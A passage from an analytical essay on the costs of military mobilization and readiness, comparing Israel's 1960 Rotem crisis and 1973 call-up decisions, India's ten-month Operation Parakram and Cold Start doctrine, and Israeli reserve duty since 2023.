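Powell's article also covers the dangers that make up *d*. A state that is losing strength may attack now because its rival cannot commit to being generous once it is stronger. A first-strike advantage has a similar effect, since a state that negotiates gives the other side the chance to strike first. In his simplest cases, the same arithmetic applies to both dangers. If war would destroy 20 percent of what is at stake and the states value the future highly, some deal can satisfy both sides unless the odds of winning shift by more than 25 percentage points.

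This is a large shift, and Game Theory 101's *Preemptive War*, a short teaching page, concludes that first-strike advantages alone rarely cause wars. It adds that smaller advantages can still contribute to wars that start for other reasons, because they leave less room for a deal. A daily cost of readiness can do the same. Israel's first-strike advantage in the air was unusually large, as its destruction of most of Egypt's warplanes later confirmed, so 1967 may be one of the few cases in which that advantage was enough to cause a war on its own.

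Leventoğlu and Slantchev, in *The Armed Peace*, object that the theory of shifting power does not explain how fighting solves the problem. In their model, war is a series of battles, and the sides can make peace between them. Because both sides want to settle early, neither can credibly threaten to fight for long after a surprise attack. The attacker therefore expects a short war with limited losses, and deterrence fails. In the rule, expecting an early ceasefire lowers *W*.

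New weapons can also shift the balance of power. Bas and Coe (2011) find that when one side already has a new weapon, war to stop the other from getting it is more likely if the expected shift is large, probable and lasting. They use the Six-Day War as one of their nuclear examples. Egypt, too, may have had its own reasons to think that waiting would weaken its position.

History suggests that states rarely attack just because they expect to be attacked. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter counted only three preemptive wars in about a century. An article from the Carnegie Council lists them as the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Six-Day War. An essay on E-International Relations also cites Reiter on the suspicion and fear in Israel in 1967. If he is right, most standoffs between armies on alert do not end with one side attacking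 out of fear, and Israel's decision is a poor basis for predicting what other governments will do.

Van Evera argues that real or perceived advantages in moving first plausibly contributed to seven major wars since 1740. They are Reiter's three, the War of the Austrian Succession, Germany's attack on Norway in 1940, and the Arab-Israeli wars of 1956 and 1973. The two counts disagree less than they seem to, because Van Evera covers a longer period and includes indirect effects. For example, states may hide their strength for fear of provoking an attack, and so mislead each other about who would win. Van Evera also thinks large first-move advantages are rare but governments often imagine them.

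The count could also be too high. Kurtulus would remove 1967, which would leave two. The Carnegie Council article, however, describes Israel's attack as the one clearly justified case of preemption, and preventive wars as common if one accepts the attackers' own explanations. The count therefore depends largely on whether historians classify a war by what its leaders feared, what they said, or what the enemy was actually planning.

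A more serious limit is that Reiter counted only wars. His figure is the share of them that began as preemptive attacks. Measuring how often two mobilized armies face each other and then go home requires looking at the crises that ended without a war.

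## Israel in 1960 and 1973: alerts that ended without war, and a call-up that came late

Israel had been through a similar crisis seven years before the Six-Day War. In February 1960 Egypt moved a large force into Sinai, Israel sent troops to face it, and within about six weeks both armies had withdrawn. Israelis call this the Rotem crisis, after the code name of the Israeli army's emergency orders.

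### The Rotem crisis

The 1960 crisis, like that of 1967, began on the Syrian border. Egypt and Syria were then a single state, the United Arab Republic, with Nasser as president. On 31 January 1960 Syrian forces shelled Israeli positions, an Israeli policeman died, and Israeli infantry raided the Syrian village of al-Tawafiq the same night. In mid-February Nasser received reports that Israel was massing troops to attack Syria around the 22nd. Most of the reports were false, and they probably came from the Soviet Union. He began sending his army across the Suez Canal on 17 February, and his main divisions followed in radio silence.

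Israel did not know the size of the move until 24 February, a week later. Its military intelligence had heard of Nasser's order early, but the government feared inflaming the situation and delayed reconnaissance flights until the Americans passed on a warning. Photographs from the flights showed some 500 Egyptian tanks and tank destroyers facing Israel's 20 to 30 tanks in the south. Rabin, then chief of operations, wrote to Weizman, the air force commander, that everything depended on his planes for the next 24 hours.

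The army asked for a large call-up of reservists, but Prime Minister Ben-Gurion allowed only 7,000, the minimum for keeping up a high alert over a long period. Most of the units that went to the border were regulars. Ben-Gurion wanted to avoid anything that Egypt might take for preparations to attack, so the censors kept the alert out of the newspapers and he told the editors in person what not to print. If the Egyptian divisions had stayed, Israel might have had to keep troops in the desert indefinitely, and it could easily afford 7,000 reservists. At the 1967 average output of IL 36 per worker per day, they would have cost about IL 250,000 a day in lost output, a twentieth of the daily cost of the call-up in the last days of May 1967.

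Diplomacy did little to end the standoff. Dag Hammarskjöld, the UN Secretary-General, did not think the situation serious enough to intervene. He did point out that Egypt had told the UN about one of the Israeli reconnaissance flights without filing a complaint, which suggested that it did not want trouble either. On 27 February the Egyptian air force resumed its ordinary exercises, and other signs of a lower alert followed. Ben-Gurion and his chief of staff then started sending reservists home. By 5 March all but 400 had left, although the Egyptian divisions were still in Sinai. The divisions began to withdraw on 9 March and kept withdrawing through the second half of the month.

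So Israel stood down first, relying on an intelligence service that had just taken a week to detect an army on the border. This was a gamble, but a fairly good one for several reasons. Nasser believed he was protecting Syria, so when no attack on Syria came he could say he had succeeded, and the Egyptian newspaper Al-Ahram did say so. The Israeli public knew too little about the crisis to feel humiliated by how it ended. Egypt had also left the Straits of Tiran open and the UN force in place, so Israel would lose nothing from a return to the old positions. In the terms of the decision rule, peace was likely, a settlement required no concessions from Israel, and the daily cost of readiness was tiny.

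After the 1960 crisis, Israel decided it could not accept another Egyptian build-up on the border and spent heavily on better intelligence. Egypt concluded from the crisis that it could move its army into Sinai to restrain Israel without having to fight. Jamal Mat'lum, a retired Egyptian general, said in 1992 that Egypt's leaders may have entered the 1967 crisis expecting a show of force that would end like the one in 1960.

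In May 1967 Rabin and Weizman also thought at first that they were seeing a repeat of Rotem. The first call-up that month, a quiet one of about 16,000 men, looks like Ben-Gurion's response on a somewhat larger scale. Expecting a repeat probably saved Israel some money, because it kept most reservists at work for another week. But in 1967 Nasser moved his troops in full public view, to great enthusiasm in the Arab world, and then dismissed the UN force and closed the straits, so he could no longer withdraw unnoticed. If Mat'lum is right, the painless ending of 1960 made the next crisis more likely to start without making it any easier to end.

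### The Blue-White alert of 1973

Even while it held Sinai and the Golan Heights, Israel relied on reservists for three quarters of its army, so it had to decide at each warning of war whether to call them up.

Such warnings came repeatedly. In November 1972 the Mossad reported that Anwar Sadat, who had succeeded Nasser, had ordered his army to open fire at the end of December. According to Israel State Archives' *December 1972*, which summarizes the minutes, Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, told the prime minister, Golda Meir, that the chance of an Egyptian attempt to cross the canal was close to zero. Meir thought that war "isn't logical, it shouldn't happen, but it might". David Elazar, the chief of staff, accepted Zeira's estimate but wanted the army to prepare because Sadat could act illogically. In the following weeks news came that Sadat had dropped the plan for the time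 being.

The next warnings were more serious. On 24 April 1973 Zeira told ministers of reports that Egypt and Syria might start a war within a month, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF releases Yom Kippur War archives giving insight into decision making*. He did not believe them. Shalom (2024), in *The Roots of the “Preconception” before the Yom Kippur War*, quotes him telling the same meeting that the likelihood of Egypt opening fire in May was "very small", because Egypt knew it was the weaker side. Elazar and Dayan, still defense minister, prepared for war anyway, and the army raised its readiness under the name Blue-White. May and the summer passed without an attack.

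Elazar later told the commission that investigated the war that this had cost 60 million shekels above the existing budget, according to Ynetnews' *Ex-IDF chief's testimony reveals truth hidden from public*. Israel did not adopt the shekel until 1980, so he must have meant pounds. IL 60 million was worth about $14 million in 1973. That sum would have been half a percent of national product in 1967, but the economy had grown a great deal since, so it was a smaller share by 1973.

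Elazar was counting extra military spending, so his figure is not directly comparable with the estimates of lost output for 1967. It may include equipment and preparations that were still useful in October. He described the operation as an effort to improve readiness in every area, which sounds more like a program of purchases and redeployment than a mass call-up. But *Pre-Emption and Israeli Decision-Making in 1967 and 1973* (Sudetic, 2014) refers to a mobilization of reserves that May. If many reservists served, the full cost was higher than IL 60 million.

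Sudetic adds that the mobilization seemed to deter Egypt from an imminent attack, and that this made Israelis more confident. It may have, but Sadat had also held back in December, when Israel had done much less. Elazar believed that fear of a military failure had stopped the Egyptians at the end of 1971 as well. After three scares in about eighteen months, none of which led to war, it is hard to credit the alert with preventing war the third time. An Israeli minister could reasonably have concluded instead that Zeira had been right and the IL 60 million had been wasted.

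### The late call-up of October 1973

On 6 October 1973, Yom Kippur, Egypt and Syria attacked while most of Israel's reservists were still at home. One possible explanation is that Israel's leaders felt foolish after paying for an alert in the spring and hesitated to pay for another in the autumn.

Israel's leaders hesitated in 1973. Syrian forces had been massing opposite the Golan Heights since September, and the Egyptian army was assembling along the canal for what it called an exercise. On 5 October Elazar put the regular army on high alert and reinforced the front lines, but he did not call up the reserves. The decisive warning, from a Mossad source close to Sadat, reached Israel at about four the next morning, ten hours before the attack. According to the Jewish Virtual Library's *The 1973 Yom Kippur War*, mobilization started about five hours after the warning, and the first reservists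 were just arriving at their bases when the war began.

Part of the delay came from an argument about how many reservists to call up. CIE's *1973 Agranat Commission* (2010), which translates parts of the minutes, shows Elazar asking for 200,000 at a meeting shortly after eight that morning, while Dayan proposed 50,000 to 60,000. Dayan feared that a full call-up would look like a decision to start a war, and he wanted to add more troops only if things got worse. Elazar answered that the world would react the same way to 70,000 as to 200,000, and that people could accuse Israel of whatever they liked as long as it won. He also warned that anyone the army did not call up that day would not be ready to fight until Monday. Meir sided with him. Nobody in these passages mentions the expense, but they expected war within hours and had little reason to.

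The days before are a better test of the claim. The Agranat Commission (1974), an official inquiry under the president of the Supreme Court, found that there had been an unjustified delay in mobilizing. In its view Elazar should have recommended a partial call-up at the start of that week, and an extensive one by the morning of Friday 5 October at the latest. It gave three reasons for the failure:

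- Military intelligence held to what Israelis called "the conception". This was the belief that Egypt would not go to war until it had the air power to strike Israel's airfields, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt.
- Zeira had promised that he could always give enough warning for an orderly call-up, and the army had built its defense plans on that promise.
- His analysts explained away the reports they received in the last days as an Egyptian exercise and a Syrian defensive deployment.

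These reasons do not include the cost of the spring alert. That is not conclusive, because the commission published only part of its findings, but the other explanations do not mention the cost either. Harkabi, in *Interlude Complacent Alert*, attributes the late call-up to overconfidence, to fear that total mobilization would escalate the crisis, and to the belief that the Arabs were only holding an exercise. Elazar had good reason to look for excuses after the commission recommended his dismissal, but he did not blame the budget. In a paper released after his death, he wrote that some 400 intelligence reports had never reached him and that Dayan had waited for Meir's approval before calling up two reserve divisions, according to JTA's *Document Written by Elazar Two Years Ago, Released After His Death* (1976).

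Ben-Zvi (1995), in *Perception, Misperception and Surprise in the Yom Kippur War*, disagrees with the commission and argues that Dayan and others did come to see the threat. After visiting the Golan Heights on 26 September, Dayan was increasingly worried about a limited Syrian attack there, regardless of the general theory. If so, something other than the intelligence estimate must have stopped leaders from mobilizing. Expense could have been part of the reason, but Ben-Zvi's explanation is that they thought too little of the Arab armies. INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War* likewise concludes that Elazar and Dayan misjudged the risk that the regular army would struggle to hold until the reserves arrived. On the second day of the war, Dayan admitted to Meir that he had underestimated the enemy's strength and exaggerated Israel's own.

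The likely cost of an earlier call-up also counts against the claim. Soon after the war Elazar conceded that it would have looked different if the army had called up its reserves 24 or 48 hours earlier (JTA's *Elazar Defends Army's Conduct of War*). At the 1967 rate, mobilizing 200,000 reservists for two days would have cost about IL 14 million in lost output. Even if output per worker had tripled in money terms by 1973, the cost would have been about IL 42 million, less than the IL 60 million the army had spent on Blue-White. A call-up on 5 October would have cost even less, because that Friday was the eve of Yom Kippur and almost nobody in Israel would have been at work on the Saturday.

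Elazar could not have known on Friday that two days would be enough. If the Egyptian exercise had gone on for a month, the call-up might have too. But in the spring he had been willing to spend heavily on a danger he called low, though he also thought it the highest since 1967. An alert is worth its cost when the chance of war is greater than the cost of the alert divided by the extra loss from being caught without one. If surprise would add IL 1 billion to the cost of a war, an alert costing IL 60 million is worthwhile when the chance of war is above 6 percent. Elazar told the commission that in the army's terminology "slim chances mean 'will not happen.'" Someone who thinks the chance is zero will not pay anything for an alert, so the estimate of the chance of war probably explains nearly all of the delay.

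The Blue-White alert may have done more harm by making people less likely to trust later warnings. On the morning of the attack, Meir asked Zeira whether this time was different, since there had been talk of war, and dates for it, before. He said it was, but added that Sadat might still not give the order.

### When readiness is too expensive to keep up

Expense did affect Israel's readiness in 1973, but through a decision made in 1972. When the commission asked Elazar why he had not kept the army on its highest alert, he answered that in 1972 he had ordered his headquarters to put more resources into building up the army and fewer into day-to-day alertness. He said constant high alert might seem safer but could leave the army weaker if war came years later.

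This was a sensible choice, and any country with an army of civilians has to make some version of it. It also meant that Israel's safety depended on learning of an attack in time. The army's plans assumed about 48 hours of warning. Elazar said he had always counted on at least a basic warning, but the commission found no grounds for such an absolute promise of one. Because an intelligence service costs far less than a permanent call-up, it is tempting to believe that good intelligence can replace mobilized troops.

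The high daily cost of keeping reserves in the field gives a government a reason to end the wait once it has called them up. It also gives the government a reason to delay the call-up and accept a reassuring intelligence estimate, which may let the enemy strike first.

Ben-Gurion took much the same risk in 1960 as Elazar and Dayan did in 1973, with no firmer knowledge of his enemy's intentions. He was lucky that Nasser was not planning to invade. If Nasser had been, historians would probably describe Rotem as a disaster caused by complacency.

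An enemy with a standing army can exploit the cost of keeping reserves mobilized. Sudetic notes that before 1967 Israel's neighbors could have squeezed concessions from it by forcing it to mobilize and demobilize repeatedly. By 1973 Egypt had held so many exercises near the Suez Canal that Israeli analysts thought they knew what one looked like. Israel had to answer each exercise with an expensive call-up or ignore it, and each one it safely ignored made the next seem less alarming.

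Israel could in principle have gone on alert for all four scares, in late 1971, December 1972, spring 1973 and October 1973. At IL 60 million each, the alerts would have cost IL 240 million. The war killed 2,569 Israeli soldiers and destroyed 407 tanks, so the expense would have been justified if readiness had prevented even a modest part of those losses. But nobody in 1971 knew that the fourth scare would be the one that ended in war, and if there had been forty scares, going on alert for all of them would have cost IL 2.4 billion.

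Partial measures are the obvious compromise, and Israel tried them in both 1960 and 1973. Whether they are enough depends on what the enemy does. No war came in 1960, so Ben-Gurion's 7,000 reservists were never tested. Elazar's alert of 5 October 1973 covered only the regular army, and the next day 177 Israeli tanks on the Golan Heights faced 1,400 Syrian ones. Late mobilization also created transport problems. Zvi Tzur, Dayan's assistant, told Meir on 7 October that the army had never planned to move all its tanks to the front in half a day. It did not have enough transporters, so the tanks were driving there and wearing out their tracks.

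## India in 2001–02: ten months of mobilization without war

In December 2001 India began Operation Parakram, a mobilization against Pakistan named after a Hindi word for valor. It lasted ten months, compared with Israel's three-week wait in 1967. India and Pakistan twice came close to war, but the mobilization ended with the troops returning to barracks.

On 13 December 2001 five gunmen attacked the parliament building in New Delhi while much of the country's leadership was inside. Twelve people died, including the attackers. India blamed Lashkar-e-Taiba and, soon afterward, Jaish-e-Mohammed, two Pakistan-based militant groups fighting Indian rule in Kashmir. It demanded that Pakistan close the groups' offices, freeze their money, arrest their leaders and hand over twenty men India accused of terrorism. Within days a cabinet committee under Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee ordered India's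 largest mobilization since its 1971 war with Pakistan.

### Three weeks to reach the border

India sent about 500,000 soldiers to the border. The defensive corps were stationed nearby and ready within 72 to 96 hours, according to Indian Defence Review (2011). But any large attack depended on three "strike corps", each built around an armored division and based far from the border. They took almost three weeks to arrive, so India could not launch a major offensive until the first week of January.

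Pakistan was badly placed at first because part of its army was on the Afghan border helping the Americans hunt for al-Qaeda. *To the Brink* (Stolar 2008), a study based on interviews with Indian officials, quotes an officer who said Pakistani troops laid out rocks in place of mines until real ones arrived. Pakistan used the three weeks India took to mobilize to move two corps back from the Afghan border.

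### January and June 2002

Brajesh Mishra, Vajpayee's national security adviser, told Stolar that India was ready to cross the border by 6 or 7 January and that the cabinet committee had unanimously decided to do so. An officer in Punjab said he was due to attack around 11 January. American officials then asked India to wait for a speech by Pakistan's president, General Pervez Musharraf. On 12 January, Musharraf promised that no group would be allowed to carry on terrorism in the name of Kashmir, and the committee postponed the attack.

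By contrast, Jaswant Singh, the foreign minister, told Stolar that there had not even been a risk of full-scale war. Both men were speaking more than four years later, and the government's records remain closed. The officer had received orders and held rehearsals, so the army's preparations were real, but that doesn't show whether Vajpayee would have let it attack.

The second crisis began on 14 May, when gunmen dressed as Indian soldiers attacked the family quarters of an army camp at Kaluchak in Jammu and killed soldiers' wives and children. Vajpayee told troops in Kashmir that the time had come for a decisive battle. In a speech on 27 May, Musharraf repeated his promise to stop terrorism from Pakistan. Mishra thought this ended the crisis, but the next day Singh called the speech "disappointing and dangerous". In early June, Pakistani officials were still blacking out towns in case of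 air raids.

Richard Armitage, the US deputy secretary of state, flew to both capitals on 6 and 7 June. He told the Indians that Musharraf had promised to permanently end infiltration into Indian Kashmir. Within three days India called its warships back to port and reopened its airspace to Pakistani aircraft. The army stayed at the border for another four months. On 16 October the government ordered it home, calling the withdrawal a strategic relocation.

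### The expense of ten months

Phadnis (2003), *Parakram cost put at Rs 6,500 crore*, gives the most detailed account of the expense (a crore is ten million). By the army's figures, wear on equipment was the largest item, at Rs 1,300 crore. Transport and fuel came to Rs 850 crore, pay and allowances to Rs 700 crore, mines, ammunition and stores to Rs 550 crore, and compensation to civilians to Rs 350 crore. The rest of the total covered the navy, the air force, the coast guard, the withdrawal, and the clearing of about a million mines.

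The pay item comes to Rs 14,000 per soldier, or about $290. This is too little for a full year's wages, so it was probably mostly extra allowances. The cost of mobilization should exclude regular wages, since India would have paid them anyway.

Other estimates vary widely. The table compares them with India's national product, which was about Rs 25 trillion, or a little over $500 billion, in 2002.

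| Estimate | Source | Share of a year's national product |
|---|---|---|
| Rs 7 crore a day, or Rs 2,100 crore in all | Indian Defence Review | 0.08% |
| Rs 6,500 crore | Phadnis | 0.26% |
| Rs 8,000 crore | Indian Defence Review; Krishnan and Dogra | 0.32% |
| $2 billion | Ladwig | 0.4% |
| Over $3 billion | The Week | 0.6% |

The lowest figure came from the government's National Security Advisory Board and probably leaves out the cost of moving the army to the border and back. Ladwig (2008), in *An Overview and Assessment of the Indian Army's Cold Start Strategy*, and The Week (2021) give the two figures in dollars without a breakdown.

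Indian Defence Review attributes the Rs 8,000 crore figure to a statement that George Fernandes, the defense minister, made to parliament in October 2002. The attribution, or at least its date, is doubtful. According to the Press Information Bureau's *Gains Accrued from Mobilization of Armed Forces* (2002), Fernandes told the upper house on 27 November that the expenditure could be assessed only once redeployment was complete. In May 2003, *Burden Of Peace* (Krishnan and Dogra, 2003) gave Rs 8,000 crore as an estimate while army headquarters was still adding up the bill. The true cost was probably between Rs 6,500 crore and Rs 8,000 crore.

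Israel lost 0.5 to 0.8 percent of a year's output in three weeks in 1967. India spent about half as much, relative to its economy, over a period fourteen times as long. This came to Rs 22 crore to Rs 26 crore a day, or 0.3 to 0.4 percent of its daily output. In the last days before the 1967 war, Israel was losing 15 to 21 percent of its daily output, roughly fifty times India's share.

The Israeli figure measures lost output and the Indian one measures military spending, but the two would still differ if each included both costs. Israel also had to supply its army in the field. India's lost output was mostly in border districts, where farmers could not work their land, and the compensation payments already cover some of it.

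India's burden was so much lighter mainly because its soldiers were professionals. In 1967 Israel pulled about a fifth of its labor force out of civilian jobs. India's half a million troops equaled about one in 800 of its workers, and they had no civilian jobs to leave. In this respect India resembled Egypt in 1967.

The Indian treasury didn't need much new money either. Phadnis reports that the armed forces had returned about Rs 6,000 crore unspent the year before, nearly the whole cost of the operation. The expense was greater for Pakistan relative to its economy. Musharraf put his country's bill at $1.4 billion, close to 2 percent of its national product, a share about six times India's.

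### Deaths, strain and worn equipment

The official death tolls appear to conflict. According to a 2004 report by the Indian parliament's defense committee, the army lost 473 soldiers and had 1,401 wounded between 19 December 2001 and 16 October 2002. But Fernandes had told parliament in July 2003 that 798 had died, according to Dawn's *798 Indian troops died in standoff* (2003).

Most of the difference comes from the dates. Fernandes counted up to July 2003. Krishnan and Dogra counted 387 deaths in the operation up to April 2003 and another 285 soldiers killed in terrorist attacks, for a total of 672, or about 42 a month. Three more months at that rate would bring the total to 798.

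Many of these soldiers would have died even without the mobilization, since the army was already fighting militants in Kashmir. The defense ministry told the committee that only 60 of the 473 died laying mines, and attributed the rest to counterterrorist operations, attacks by militants and similar causes. Krishnan and Dogra list 75 deaths from mines, 109 from accidents and 104 from psychological stress or harsh conditions; the ministry did not mention the last two groups separately. The total of 288 is a better estimate of how many soldiers died because of the mobilization, though some of the accidents would have happened in any year. Krishnan and Dogra put the civilian toll from mines at about 300.

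Some of the mine deaths were avoidable. The parliamentary committee was shocked to learn that the army had used outdated mines with defective fuses, and it asked for a new inquiry.

According to Indian Defence Review, morale was at an all-time high in early January, but it later fell. An infantry officer in Rajasthan told Krishnan and Dogra that the long alert wore on everyone's nerves, as rumors kept spreading that war was a week or a month away. A serving general said it was lucky that no war had come toward the end, because the army would have struggled. If he was right, by the autumn India was still paying to keep its army mobilized but getting little readiness in return. Israel's 1967 mobilization was too short for its tanks and crews to reach that point.

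### Why India did not attack

The expense of mobilization was a very weak reason for India to attack. Staying mobilized cost Rs 26 crore a day. If a war would have cost 1 percent of a year's national product, or Rs 25,000 crore, waiting was worthwhile as long as the chance of a peaceful end was above 0.1 percent a day, or 3 percent a month. This leaves aside the military effects of delay and the drawbacks of a settlement. A 1 percent risk of a nuclear exchange that destroyed a year's output would double the expected cost of war and halve the required chance. None of the officials Stolar quotes gave the expense as a reason to attack.

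The loss of surprise mattered much more. General Padmanabhan, the army chief, later said that India's objectives were most achievable in January, less so in February and even less so in March. By June the Pakistanis were dug in, and an officer in Rajasthan thought an offensive would need 10 to 20 days longer than in January. He also expected foreign governments to stop any war quickly, so India might not get those extra days. Analysts put India's overall advantage in combat forces at only about 1.15 to 1.

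Israeli generals in 1967 cited the same kind of change as a reason to hurry, but in India's case most of it had already happened by the second crisis, so it was a reason not to attack at all. Pakistan's own mobilization also largely canceled the advantage that, in Slantchev's model, makes a mobilized state more willing to fight.

American mediation gave India a reason to wait, and at both peaks it came with a public promise from Musharraf. American analysts regard Armitage's June visit as the turning point, but Mishra and Vikram Sood, the head of India's foreign intelligence service, played it down. Indian officials had some reason to do so, since they would not have wanted to seem to be following Washington's instructions. India took its first steps back within three days of the visit, which suggests that the visit at least gave the government a good moment to do so. But the mediation worked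 on leaders who wanted a way out. Mishra said that India was reluctant to go to war and used every opportunity to postpone it.

Indian officials also insisted that nuclear weapons had little to do with their restraint. Singh wrote that "a nuclear dimension just did not exist". The political scientists Sumit Ganguly and Devin Hagerty, whom Stolar cites, argue that fear of Pakistan's nuclear weapons ultimately held India back.

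Ganguly and Hagerty are probably closer to the truth, though Indian leaders may not have felt the fear very strongly. Sood told Stolar that his agency thought only a short, limited war was possible between nuclear powers, so the weapons had already reduced what India could hope to gain. Khalid Kidwai, the general who ran Pakistan's nuclear planning, had said that Pakistan might use nuclear weapons if India conquered a large part of its territory or destroyed a large part of its army or air force. India had built its strike corps to do roughly that. Mishra nevertheless expected an all-out war and thought the nuclear risk was small. Sood did not know that Mishra was planning for an all-out war. Stolar reasonably takes this as evidence against the theory that nuclear weapons make leaders think clearly.

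India could also stand down more safely than Israel could in 1967. Pakistan had mobilized in response to India and was not threatening to invade, and the Indian corps that defended the border were based close to it anyway. According to Indian Defence Review, India withdrew because the cabinet committee belatedly recognized that returns were diminishing. Krishnan and Dogra write that it withdrew because the committee realized the toll on men and machinery. The daily strain of staying ready therefore pushed India toward withdrawal rather than war.

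### What India gained

In his November reply, Fernandes listed the gains as Musharraf's two speeches, the banning of some militant groups, a fall in infiltration, and the state elections held in Kashmir in September and October 2002. The elections may help explain why the troops stayed all summer. Mishra later argued that the peace process of the following years could begin only because both countries had come close to war.

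Many Indian officers disagreed. The former navy chief Sushil Kumar called Parakram the "most punishing mistake" for the armed forces and said it had no military objective, according to Rediff (2011). Pakistan handed over none of the twenty wanted men. Ladwig adds that deaths from terrorist attacks in Kashmir kept rising in later years. CLAWS (2025), an Indian army research center, reports that the government never did an internal cost-benefit analysis.

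Infiltration did fall for a while. But India could also have avoided a war by not mobilizing, so avoiding one is a weak justification for spending Rs 8,000 crore, even though that was not a high price for avoiding a war. The spending is easier to defend as a way to obtain Musharraf's promises, but the attack at Kaluchak showed how little India could rely on them.

### Cold Start

The army concluded that it had been too slow, and in April 2004 it announced a new plan, which became known as Cold Start. The plan addressed Parakram's failures directly, though Ahmed, in *India's Limited War Doctrine*, traces the thinking behind it back to the Kargil War of 1999. In Ladwig's account, eight smaller battle groups of tanks, infantry and artillery would replace the three strike corps. Three to five of these groups would enter Pakistan within 72 to 96 hours of an order and seize territory 50 to 80 kilometers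 deep, which India could trade for concessions. Shallow attacks were supposed to give Pakistan no reason to use nuclear weapons.

A faster plan could make a crisis safer by making it easier to wait. If units can attack within four days from bases near the border, the government can leave its troops in barracks instead of keeping half a million men in the desert to preserve the option. This avoids wear on their tanks and strain on the soldiers. A threat of limited attacks is also easier to believe than a threat of all-out war, so it might deter Pakistan from supporting militants.

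The speed would also remove the time in which diplomacy had worked. If India had been able to attack within 96 hours of an order on 15 December 2001, its troops could have crossed the border by the 19th, more than three weeks before Musharraf's first speech. Ladwig reports that some supporters saw this as an advantage, because they wanted to strike before the United States could intervene and before India's own politicians could lose their nerve. In 2002 the politicians' hesitation may have prevented a war between two nuclear powers.

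Pakistan might also not regard the attacks as limited. In earlier wars neither side had advanced more than 15 to 20 kilometers into the other's territory, and several of Pakistan's main cities and roads lie near the border. Ladwig warned that Cold Start could lead Pakistan to lower its threshold for using nuclear weapons or to build small nuclear weapons for the battlefield. Pakistan did build such weapons, and according to a paper published by Carnegie India, India's strategies of punishment helped motivate it to do so. In an earlier article, *A Cold Start for Hot Wars* (2007), Ladwig argued that having a quick option would put politicians under more pressure to use it in a crisis.

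Cold Start probably makes readiness cheaper but war more likely once a crisis has begun. The saving is less useful than it looks, because the expense of keeping the army mobilized had not been pushing India toward war.

India has not tested the plan in a war. In 2008 the army still lacked most of the mobile artillery and helicopters that Ladwig thought it needed. After gunmen from Pakistan attacked Mumbai that November, India put its air force on high alert but did not immediately mobilize, according to the Arms Control Association's *Banking on an Outsider*.

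By 2025 India had a quicker option that did not depend on moving an army. On 7 May, fifteen days after gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam in Kashmir, it struck targets in Pakistan with missiles and aircraft. The fighting ended in a ceasefire on 10 May. India reached the point of attacking faster than in 2002, which fits Ladwig's warning about quick options. Neither side used nuclear weapons, but India did not send battle groups across the border, so the fighting offers little evidence of how Pakistan would respond to Cold Start.

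## Israel since 2023: long reserve duty and the wait before the 2026 strikes on Iran

In October 2023 Israel called up more reservists than it had in 1967. Oren argued that month that the country could not keep so many people mobilized indefinitely. The army sent most of them home within months, but it kept calling them back in rotation for more than two years. *Reserve Duty in Israel 2026* (Oberman, Debowy and Silverman, 2026) puts the average reservist's total service since the war began at 233 days.

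Most of this service was in a war already under way. Hamas, the Palestinian group that ruled Gaza, attacked Israel on 7 October, and Israel invaded Gaza three weeks later. The northern border was closer to a standoff. Hezbollah, an armed group in Lebanon backed by Iran, began launching rockets and drones that October, and nearly 60,000 Israelis had to leave their homes near the border, according to *Israel's Security Cabinet makes return of northern residents an official war goal* (Benson, 2024). The army kept forces there for eleven months without starting a major offensive. The two sides still exchanged fire, which by September 2024 had killed hundreds of people in Lebanon, mostly fighters, and dozens of soldiers and civilians on the Israeli side, Al-Monitor (2024) reported.

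### How many workers were away

The army called up nearly 300,000 reservists at the start of the war, according to The Times of Israel's *IDF to draw down reserve deployments by 30% amid soaring fatigue*. The full call-up of 1967 was about 185,000, but it took a fifth of a much smaller labor force. In the last quarter of 2023, reserve duty kept 147,000 workers away from their jobs all week, or about 3 percent of the labor force. This count, from survey data in the Bank of Israel's *The Labor Market*, leaves out students and others without jobs.

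The table shows the number of absences during the eleven months of waiting in the north and the offensive that ended the wait. It values each absence at NIS 38,000 a month, the Bank's estimate of what a reservist's service costs the economy. (NIS is the new Israeli shekel, worth about 27 US cents in 2024 and 32 cents in March 2026.) The figures cover all fronts, not just the northern border.

| Quarter | Workers away all week | Cost per month |
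|---|---|---|
| October–December 2023 | 147,000 | NIS 5.6 billion |
| January–March 2024 | 75,000 | NIS 2.9 billion |
| April–June 2024 | 40,000 | NIS 1.5 billion |
| July–September 2024 | 33,000 | NIS 1.3 billion |
| October–December 2024 (Lebanon offensive) | 59,000 | NIS 2.2 billion |
| January–March 2025 | 21,000 | NIS 0.8 billion |

Even the first quarter's figure, about 3.5 percent of national output, was well below the 15 to 21 percent Israel was losing in the last days before the 1967 war.

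An average of 59,000 workers were away on reserve duty in 2024 and 33,000 in 2025, including those who missed only part of the week. Before the war the number was about 3,200 in a typical month, according to the Israel Democracy Institute. The loss of non-Israeli workers, mainly Palestinians whom Israel had stopped admitting, contributed more to the wartime labor shortage than reserve duty did. The Bank estimated that the economy was missing 239,000 workers in 2024 and attributed nearly half of the gap to that loss.

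### What a month of reserve duty costs

The NIS 38,000 figure comes from a December 2025 statement by the Bank of Israel. Four-fifths of it is output lost during the service, measured by the reservist's wage cost plus an allowance for equipment he leaves idle. The rest is output lost later because he missed work experience or started his career late. The Bank left out the work that spouses give up and the reservist's lost leisure.

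Israel's finance ministry includes spouses and arrives at a higher number. Its 2026 estimate is NIS 53,000 a month, up from NIS 48,000 two years earlier, according to CTech's *Average cost of a reservist to the economy*. The ministry raised the estimate after finding that absent reservists aged 25 to 44 earned 42 percent more than workers who were not absent. A man of 31 to 39 costs NIS 68,000 a month, compared with NIS 39,000 for a man of 22 to 30, according to Ynet's *Month of reserve duty costs Israel up to $23,000 per soldier*.

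Early in the war the Bank of Israel had published a far lower estimate, about half a billion shekels a week for roughly 200,000 reservists, or NIS 11,000 a month each. It counted only wages and employers' contributions, and it assumed that 41 percent of reservists were under 28, when many people earn little or are still studying. The official estimates differ almost fivefold, mostly because of what they include. The later ones are better for a long mobilization because they include lost experience, which hardly matters over three weeks but does over 233 days.

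In 2025 each reservist's pay cost the state budget about NIS 800 a day, or NIS 24,000 a month, according to Globes' *Fiscal deficit to widen to fund huge draft of reserves*. Adding this to the lost output would count the same loss twice, because the payment mostly replaces a wage and so moves the loss from the reservist's household to taxpayers. The State Comptroller of Israel (2025) found that 57 percent of student reservists received only the minimum, about NIS 311 a day.

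### Families, employers and falling turnout

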